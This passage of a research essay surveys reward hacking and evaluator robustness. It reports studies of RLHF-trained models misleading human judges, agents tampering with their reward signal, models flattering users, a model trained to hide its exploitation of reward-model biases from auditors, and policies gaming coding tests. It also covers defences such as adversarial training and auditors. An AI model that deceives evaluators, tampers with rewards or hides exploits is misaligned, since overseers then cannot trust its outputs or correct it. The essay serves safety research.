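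A more realistic option is to model the judge's beliefs and correct for them. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests where ordinary RLHF had learned the wrong policy. The correction produced the best policy in three of them. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so no amount of feedback could show how much worse the user considered hiding them. The correction also requires knowing what the judge believes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) extends the approach by modelling how people interpret what they observe.

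### Convincing people of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a language model's mistakes harder for people to catch. The tasks were answering questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, with an argument for each answer, and writing programs. They trained the question-answering model using either a reward model built for the task or one built from general chat preferences. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because people who check programs tend to write a few simple tests.

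People then judged the outputs without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after training. They had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in outputs people approved | People's error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs people accepted, before → after |
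|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct after training. In the top row, people's judgements became less accurate than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, argued more consistently for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the human judge wrote but 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

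The results became widely cited as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but the training setup had serious problems. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passages and the policy saw only short extracts. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the extract didn't contain enough information to answer the question. A policy without that information can only learn to earn approval by sounding right. The programming task had a milder version of this flaw, because the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

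Chandna and colleagues then reran the general reward model experiment with a newer language model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but went back to short extracts and a reward model without the passages, accuracy stayed close to chance. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team defending the setup as realistic. They say that popular training software often cuts off long inputs, and that they withheld the passages to imitate people who have no time to check long documents.

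This is a fair description of some human judges, but it makes the experiment a study of what happens when nobody can check the answers. The human results still show that a policy trained on an automatic reward can become better at misleading real people. They say much less about how often ordinary training has this effect. (Chandna and colleagues accept that the general risk is real, and say that training on users' ratings has already led production systems to mislead people.)

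### Changing the evaluator itself

A sufficiently capable robot could also change the evaluator itself, by editing its code or influencing the feedback that trains it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses this possibility with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show which variables can affect which others. An agent can have a reason to change a variable only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that variable, to its reward.

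Let $\phi$ describe how the camera's image relates to the room, and let $\theta$ be the settings of the evaluator. The score is then $U_\theta(O_\phi(s))$, and the robot can raise it along three paths:

$$\text{action} \to s \to \text{score} \qquad \text{action} \to \phi \to \text{score} \qquad \text{action} \to \theta \to \text{score}$$

The designers want the robot to use only the path through $s$. Covering the lens uses the path through $\phi$, and rewriting the evaluator uses the path through $\theta$. Everitt and colleagues call both reward tampering. Throwing away the family's photographs uses the path through $s$, so it isn't tampering.

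They illustrate this with a simple grid world, where an agent should push diamonds but not rocks into a goal area. Two squares of the grid control the reward for each object, and stepping on one switches that reward between −1 and +1. The best strategy for a standard agent is to set both to +1 and collect everything. In another version, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds over its camera. It gets the most reward by filling its whole view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. (An agent that relies on the same camera to find its way has some reason not to do this, because the pictures also get in its own way.)

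One remedy for tampering with $\theta$ is to have the agent judge every predicted future by its current reward function. If it currently wants only diamonds, it has no reason to switch on the reward for rocks. But suppose the initial reward function wrongly favours rocks, and the agent would get the correct one by visiting the user. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its behaviour will avoid the user and gather rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent that ignores this change in behaviour when planning has no reason to avoid the user, so it ends up gathering diamonds.

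### What a second camera can fix

In the living-room example, the robot first pushes the mess behind the sofa because that plan scores highest, at 10. If the family adds a camera there, the plan's score falls to 2. The camera removes the observation error but not the value error, so the highest-scoring plan is now to throw away everything the family owns. The robot does this, and the true value falls from 2 to 1.

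Experiments clearly show the first problem, fooling the evaluator's observations. Adding white lines as depth cues stopped the robot hand from fooling its judges. Using full passages made Wen and colleagues' training useful, when it had been useless without them, in the setup that Chandna and colleagues reran.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a more general remedy by showing judges what happens next before asking for ratings. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see some of the products' features. When ratings were given straight after the conversation, a chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked, such as 8K resolution. Satisfaction rose during training while the shoppers' real benefit fell.

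In the alternative method, a language model simulated the result of each purchase, and the judge (also a language model) gave its rating after receiving that result. The simulation didn't use the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot couldn't improve the simulated result by exaggerating.

Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. The benefit score is −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

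| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. This is strong evidence that better information helps with observation error. The experiment couldn't test value error, because it gave each shopper a requirement and treated it as correct. If a shopper wanted something harmful and was still happy with it a year later, showing the judge the result would only confirm the high rating.

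The remedies for tampering have the same limit. Everitt and colleagues say their designs still leave open how to specify a good reward function.

### When the judge can change their mind

The categories overlap most when the evaluator is a person, because the same words can change both what the person believes and what they want. Anca Dragan, who then led AI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, gives two examples in her 2024 talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. Someone asks an AI system to book a table at a restaurant that is already full.

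In her first example, the system hacks the restaurant's records and puts the user's name on somebody else's reservation. The user sees a reservation and approves. This is an observation error, and the user would probably change the rating after seeing a record of what the system did.

In the other, the system persuades the user to eat somewhere else instead of admitting that the restaurant is full. If it makes false claims about the food, the user is misinformed, and accurate reviews would help. If it changes the user's tastes, it has changed the evaluator, which is closer to tampering with $\theta$. The user might then approve even after reading a full transcript. It isn't obvious whether the user's tastes from before or after the conversation should count as the true value.

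Dragan also mentions people with an addiction, who may give higher ratings to responses that feed it even though they want to quit. They see the response accurately and still approve of it, so the feedback contains a value error.

Flattery can involve both kinds of error. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering, according to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026). A user who reads a compliment knows what the model wrote and may simply enjoy it. They may also wrongly believe that their business plan is better than it is. Seeing how the business turned out would correct that belief, but they might still prefer compliments.

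*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar mixture. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the highest possible rating, but in a shopping task the model made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric. A fact-checker could check the claims, but empty rhetoric contains little to check, so a judge who likes how it sounds may keep rewarding it.

A model can also exploit one evaluator's value errors while hiding this from another. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to conceal this, then had four human teams investigate it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes this exercise and releases a public version of the model for testing such investigations. Better inspection tools could help auditors discover what the model is doing, but the reward models would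 still score its answers highly until somebody corrected their biases.

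## Whether adversarial training can make evaluators safe to optimize

One way to correct an evaluator's errors is adversarial training, which means deliberately attacking the evaluator and training it on the examples the attack finds. Researchers developed the method for image classifiers, and it has made them harder to fool but never secure. It is more difficult to apply to an evaluator because someone has to judge those examples.

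### One round of adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the training examples. Mądry and colleagues look for weights that still give a low loss after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every example:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the same problem that the panda's attacker solves, and the outer minimum is training. In practice, the two alternate.

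Take a linear classifier with two inputs and weights of 1 and 10, which answers with the sign of its score. The input $(1, 0.1)$ has a positive label, and its score is $1 + 1 = 2$. The attacker may move each input by up to 0.2. One round then goes as follows:

1. The attacker lowers both inputs by 0.2, which gives $(0.8, -0.1)$. The score falls to $0.8 - 1 = -0.2$, so the classifier is now wrong.
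2. The altered input keeps its positive label, on the assumption that such a small change can't alter the right answer.
3. Training takes one step on the altered input. With the usual logistic loss and a learning rate of 1, the weights become about 1.44 and 9.95. The altered input now scores 0.16, so the classifier gets it right.
4. The next round starts with a new attack on the new weights.

A training step on the original example would have raised both weights, but the step on the altered example lowered the second weight because the attacker can reverse the sign of the second input. Ilyas and colleagues would call that input a useful but non-robust feature, and the classifier relies on it less after repeated rounds of training.

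If the loss were close to zero for every change in $S$, no allowed attack could succeed. But nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the defence depends on how good the attack used in training is. Mądry and colleagues started projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended in many different places with nearly the same loss, which suggests that much worse changes are at least hard to find by following gradients.

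Networks trained against a weaker attack, which changed each image in one large step, learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to multi-step attacks. The network also has to be big enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against the strong attack, the networks gave the same answer to every image, although they could learn to classify unaltered images.

With large networks, the method worked well on handwritten digits. Accuracy was 98.8% on ordinary images and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. It worked less well on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under attack was 45.8% with changes to each pixel capped at 8 out of 255. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network with ordinary training.

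### Ten years of defences

Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* presents research on adversarial examples as a cautionary tale for alignment researchers. He says researchers wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and made very limited progress. He has broken many of the published defences.

One of Carlini's examples was a defense that had appeared that year at a leading computer security conference. The defended classifier was 92% accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. When he ran the paper's own attack, which was supposed to cause mistakes, accuracy rose to 100% on the images tested. Carlini changed one character of the code so that the attack moved in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

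The best defences are much better than that, but they improved slowly. In 2020, accuracy under a standard set of attacks on CIFAR-10 seemed to be rising in a roughly straight line that would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk, but it then levelled off for four years. On ImageNet, according to the FAR.AI essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a leading defence in 2023 was 74% accurate on ordinary images and 43% accurate when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 4 out of 255. The best undefended classifier was 91% accurate on ordinary images. Salvatore and colleagues' 2026 measurements suggest that the problem remains, because even their most robust networks were confident about a far larger region of image space than real images occupy.

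There is less evidence for text. FAR.AI cites Ziegler and colleagues (2022), who used adversarial training to make failures very rare in a text task but found that their language models remained exploitable. In Go, the defended versions of KataGo learned to beat known attacks but were still vulnerable to new ones.

A long run of failures doesn't prove a defence is impossible. FAR.AI points to cryptography, where codebreakers defeated one cipher after another for decades. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, but its successor from 2001 has withstood intense scrutiny. However, everyone agrees on what counts as breaking a cipher, an advantage that evaluators lack.

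### No fixed size and no free label

Step 2 of the worked example is easy to overlook. For images, it lets a program produce millions of correctly labelled training examples at no cost. An attack on an evaluator looks for the plan that the evaluator overrates most:

$$\max_{a \in A} \, [U_\theta(a) - V(a)]$$

Running this attack requires the true value $V(a)$ of each new plan, which is what the designers built the evaluator to estimate.

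There is also no sensible $\varepsilon$ to set. Deleting "not" from "do not take these pills together" changes one word and makes the advice dangerous, while rewording the whole sentence may leave its value unchanged. A commenter on the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that a tiny change to a business plan can lead to a slightly different action and then to a completely different outcome, and doubts that any smooth boundary separates the profitable plans from the rest. A reply points out that a model can learn a boundary that isn't smooth. That seems right, but copying a label to everything nearby does require something like smoothness.

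Another commenter in the thread argues that the requirements of adversarial training are hard to meet in alignment. It needs a threat model, and if the attacker is a superintelligence optimizing the world, the only safe assumption may be that it can do anything. It also needs correct labels, but asking people to judge every new case would be slow and expensive, and their judgement may also have adversarial examples.

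### Ironing out the squiggles

The essay itself is more hopeful. It revisits a 2018 exchange between two alignment researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected any function learned by gradient descent to have "weird squiggles", inputs that look ordinary but that the function labels wrongly, and wrote, "You cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power". Christiano thought it more likely that classifying every altered image correctly just takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them. He expected adversarial training to work with enough of both, and asked whether Yudkowsky would predict the opposite.

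*Ironing Out the Squiggles* leans towards Christiano's view, mainly because of an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo. They trained image classifiers to withstand changes with an overall size of up to 10, then attacked them with changes of up to 30. (Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart.) The changes that fooled these classifiers also changed what people reported seeing when shown the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds. Random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The robust classifiers' remaining errors were therefore close to human errors, as one would hope if adversarial training had taught them to see roughly as people do.

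The commenter who worried about labels sees the same experiment as bad news because it shows that small, carefully chosen changes can fool people too. Both readings are reasonable. Matching human perception is nearly the whole task for an image classifier, but an evaluator that did so would still have the exploits that human judges would also approve, and further training on human labels couldn't remove those. The commenter also suspects that adversarial training only treats symptoms, and adds that a solution that arrives ten years after the first transformative AI systems may be too late.

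Mądry and colleagues' results fit Christiano's prediction that robustness takes more capacity, and the plateau on CIFAR-10 fits Yudkowsky's pessimism about the methods people have tried. Neither result shows whether much larger networks and datasets would be enough.

### Retraining on automatically labelled attacks

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* avoids the labelling problem by attacking with answers so bad that nobody needs to judge them. The researchers took answers from their attacking policy that the target reward model scored far higher than a second reward model did. They paired each with an ordinary answer that had scored above average, and labelled the ordinary one as better.

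This method can correct only extreme errors, because strong disagreement between the two reward models is a good sign that an answer is bad, but mild disagreement gives almost no information. The correlation between the amount of disagreement and the gold score was −0.70 among the attacking policy's answers, but only −0.05 among ordinary answers.

The researchers added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked that one in turn. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. They then trained policies against the result:

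- When training on real preference data, policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model.
- The policy's best result, measured with a gold reward model, improved only slightly.
- The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.
- Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, probably because the attacks were too similar to one another.

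Earlier, Gleave worried that people might need to correct every combination of exploitable features separately. These results are mildly encouraging, because two rounds of training with about 1,000 pairs each were enough to defeat an attack that could produce any text. But the reward model had trained against that same attack, and the Go results show that such training can give little protection against a new one.

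A simpler method that requires no attack did surprisingly well. It teaches the reward model to prefer an answer to the right prompt over a random answer to another prompt. Policies trained with it were more stable than with an ordinary reward model, but less stable than with the adversarial pairs, so some of the benefit of adversarial training may come simply from showing the reward model more kinds of bad text.

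### Training against several attacks at once

Tamber and colleagues use a different assumption to get labels for free. If a program adds typos to a response, swaps some of its tokens or inserts an unrelated sentence, the result is very unlikely to be better than the original. They therefore penalize the reward model whenever the altered text $x'$ scores higher than the original $x$:

$$\max(0,\; U_\theta(x') - U_\theta(x))^2$$

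The penalty is zero if the score stays the same or falls, so it doesn't set how much lower the altered text should score. The combined method applies this penalty to three kinds of change and adds a version of Mądry and colleagues' method that alters the numbers representing each token.

Each attack on a reward model edited a response that people had rejected to try to make it outscore the preferred response. An attack could take 512 steps and try 256 candidates at each step. The averages below count a failed attack as 512 steps. The last row reports a different test, in which an attack succeeds if inserting a random sentence into a good response raises its score at all.

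| Attack | Success, ordinary training | Success, combined training | Average steps, ordinary → combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and repeated, deleted or swapped words | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 → 276 |
| Token swaps guided by the gradient | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 → 272 |
| Plausible word swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 → 83 |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% | – |

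The combined method made the first two attacks much harder but barely reduced the success rate of the third, which wasn't part of the training and doesn't need access to the reward model's weights. Tamber and colleagues caution that the high success rates partly reflect the very large number of attempts, and consider the number of steps a better measure. By that measure, the third attack also became harder.

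The third row may also overstate the reward model's errors. Replacing words with plausible alternatives could sometimes improve a rejected response, but the test counts a higher score as a failure without anyone checking whether the response improved. The evaluation therefore has the same labelling problem as the training.

Training against one type of attack often gave little protection against others. Gradient-guided token swaps still succeeded 92.7% of the time against reward models trained only on changes to the token representations. In similar tests on search-engine rankers, training against inserted text slightly increased the success of token swaps. However, making the reward models more robust only slightly reduced their accuracy. The combined method scored 62.9% on ordinary preference tests, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training.

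They also used the reward models to train an 8-billion-parameter language model. A language model then judged the resulting policies on 1,774 prompts. The policy from the combined method won 46.3% of the time and the policy from the ordinary reward model won 42.6%, with the rest tied. With a KL penalty twice as strong, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The policies from the combined method also stayed closer to the starting model.

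These differences are statistically significant but small compared with the benefit of training with any reward model. The policy from the ordinary reward model beat the starting model by 55.5% to 39.2%, and the policy from the combined method beat it by 57.5% to 38.4%. Making a reward model much harder to attack can improve the resulting policy only slightly, which makes sense if ordinary training rarely reaches the errors that these attacks find.

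### A second model to catch exploits

Retraining changes the reward model before the policy starts to optimize it. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves the reward model unchanged and adds an auditor that checks each response while the policy trains.

They first train the auditor against a "hacker", a policy rewarded for getting high scores without being caught. The auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability $p$ that a response is genuinely good. Ordinary training then begins with the auditor fixed, and the policy's reward becomes

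$$U \cdot p^{\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how severe the auditor is. In a test with 500 good responses and 500 exploits, all with high scores, the reward model gave the two groups almost the same average, 0.91 and 0.89. The auditor's average $p$ was 0.89 for the good ones and 0.21 for the exploits. With $\gamma = 2$, a typical good response therefore keeps about 79% of its reward and a typical exploit about 4%. The activations evidently contain information about exploitation that the final score loses.

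Beigi and colleagues compared the auditor with retraining on three known problems. The first is sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees. The others are overlong answers and code written to pass visible tests without solving the problem. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Gamed coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
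| Starting model | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained on answers that two reward models disagree about | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The policy remained useful with the auditor. Helpfulness was 78.6, compared with 79.2 for the ordinary reward model, and the share of coding problems solved rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. The method in the fourth row used the hacker's answers without the auditor, so the difference between the last two rows is good evidence that checking responses during training adds a benefit beyond that of the extra data.

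However, the auditor is another learned evaluator, and the policy now optimizes the product of the two evaluators' outputs. Beigi and colleagues argue that a fixed auditor can withstand this because the hacker was trying to evade it, while an ordinary policy isn't. That is plausible for the kinds of exploit the hacker found, but less so for unfamiliar kinds. Auditors trained on sycophancy or length were barely better than chance at recognizing gamed code, although using the sycophancy auditor still cut gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%.

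Beigi and colleagues also needed labels, which they got by checking their examples of good responses against a separate measure for each task, such as whether the code worked. They acknowledge that the method may miss exploits caused by faults in the preference data, because the reward model's activations would represent those exploits as good.

### Four rounds of feedback

The commenter on FAR.AI's essay expected ordinary feedback to serve the same purpose as adversarial training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, a gold reward model labeled the better answer in each pair, and a new proxy reward model was trained on those labels. A policy was then trained against the new proxy for 6,000 steps.

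The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below the starting policy's once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed above zero even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small amount of overoptimization remained whatever the researchers tried.

The choice of training comparisons and the policy's starting point mattered most. Keeping all the old comparisons worked better than using only the latest ones, though each new reward model then takes more compute to train. Starting the policy afresh in each round was the safest option. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a better reward model. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last policy and sampled from the old comparisons, the average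 gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

This supports the commenter's main claim, that feedback can keep correcting a reward model, and Gleave's advice to return the policy to an earlier state after each correction. But the commenter had expected temporary exploits to be mostly harmless, and in these experiments they did lasting harm to performance. There is no sign that the policies had learned to work against their designers, which was Gleave's more serious worry. However, the policies had only 410 million parameters and the proxies at most 160 million, so the experiments could hardly have revealed such behavior.

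The gold model also defined the right answer, so the feedback was never wrong. The experiment couldn't include exploits that fool the people giving the feedback.

### Outlasting the optimizer

No evaluator in these experiments became secure against every attack. This doesn't refute the commenter's reply that an evaluator only has to withstand a limited amount of optimization.

The results on longer training are the best support for this reply, because developers can't tell exactly when to stop training, and a reward model that stays reliable two or three times longer makes stopping late much less harmful. The policy's best result hardly improved, though, so a developer who could stop at exactly the right moment would do almost as well with the ordinary reward model.

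The margin depends on the optimizer, which weakens the reply. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with a reasoning evaluator, a policy with 8 billion parameters peaked about 2.5 times sooner than one with 4 billion. The two sets of experiments aren't directly comparable, but if a similar drop occurred here, doubling the size of the policy would use up most of the margin gained from adversarial training. FAR.AI proposes measuring this as a scaling law. Evaluators will fall further behind the policies that optimize them if robustness grows more slowly than capability as models get larger, but they may eventually catch up if it grows faster.

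A developer also has to control how much optimization happens. This is straightforward for a training run, which the developer can stop, and for a planner with a fixed search limit. Repeated audits are harder to limit. FAR.AI expects that when an expensive model fails a safety check, developers will adjust it and try again instead of abandoning it.

### Designs that tolerate exploitable parts

Carlini advises alignment researchers to avoid problems that include the adversarial-example problem, because with those "you're going to lose". FAR.AI reaches a similar conclusion and prefers fault-tolerant alignment, its term for methods that still work when some of their parts are exploitable. It considers this approach neglected and plausibly tractable, and says more work is needed.

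Some of the methods already discussed are somewhat fault-tolerant. A KL penalty leaves the reward model's errors in place but penalizes the policy for moving far enough to reach most of them. Beigi and colleagues' auditor also leaves the errors in place but removes most of the reward for using them. Returning the policy to an earlier state limits the damage when people discover an exploit late. Imitative amplification also tolerates some faults because it gives the model an incentive to avoid its copies' weak points.

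FAR.AI also suggests restricting what the main system can learn about its helpers. The helpers can't be cut off completely, because they have to interact with the system to train or inspect it. Secrecy is also weak protection, because attacks developed against one model often work on others. Another option is to detect exploitation as it happens and learn from it, but continuing to learn from attacks gives attackers some influence over the training data.

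Adding a check to a reward model helps less if both make the same mistakes, as with ensembles of reward models. Beigi and colleagues' auditor relies on the activations of the reward model it checks, so its errors are probably not independent of that model's. A check that doesn't rely on the reward model, such as running code on hidden tests, would fail for different reasons, but only some tasks allow one.
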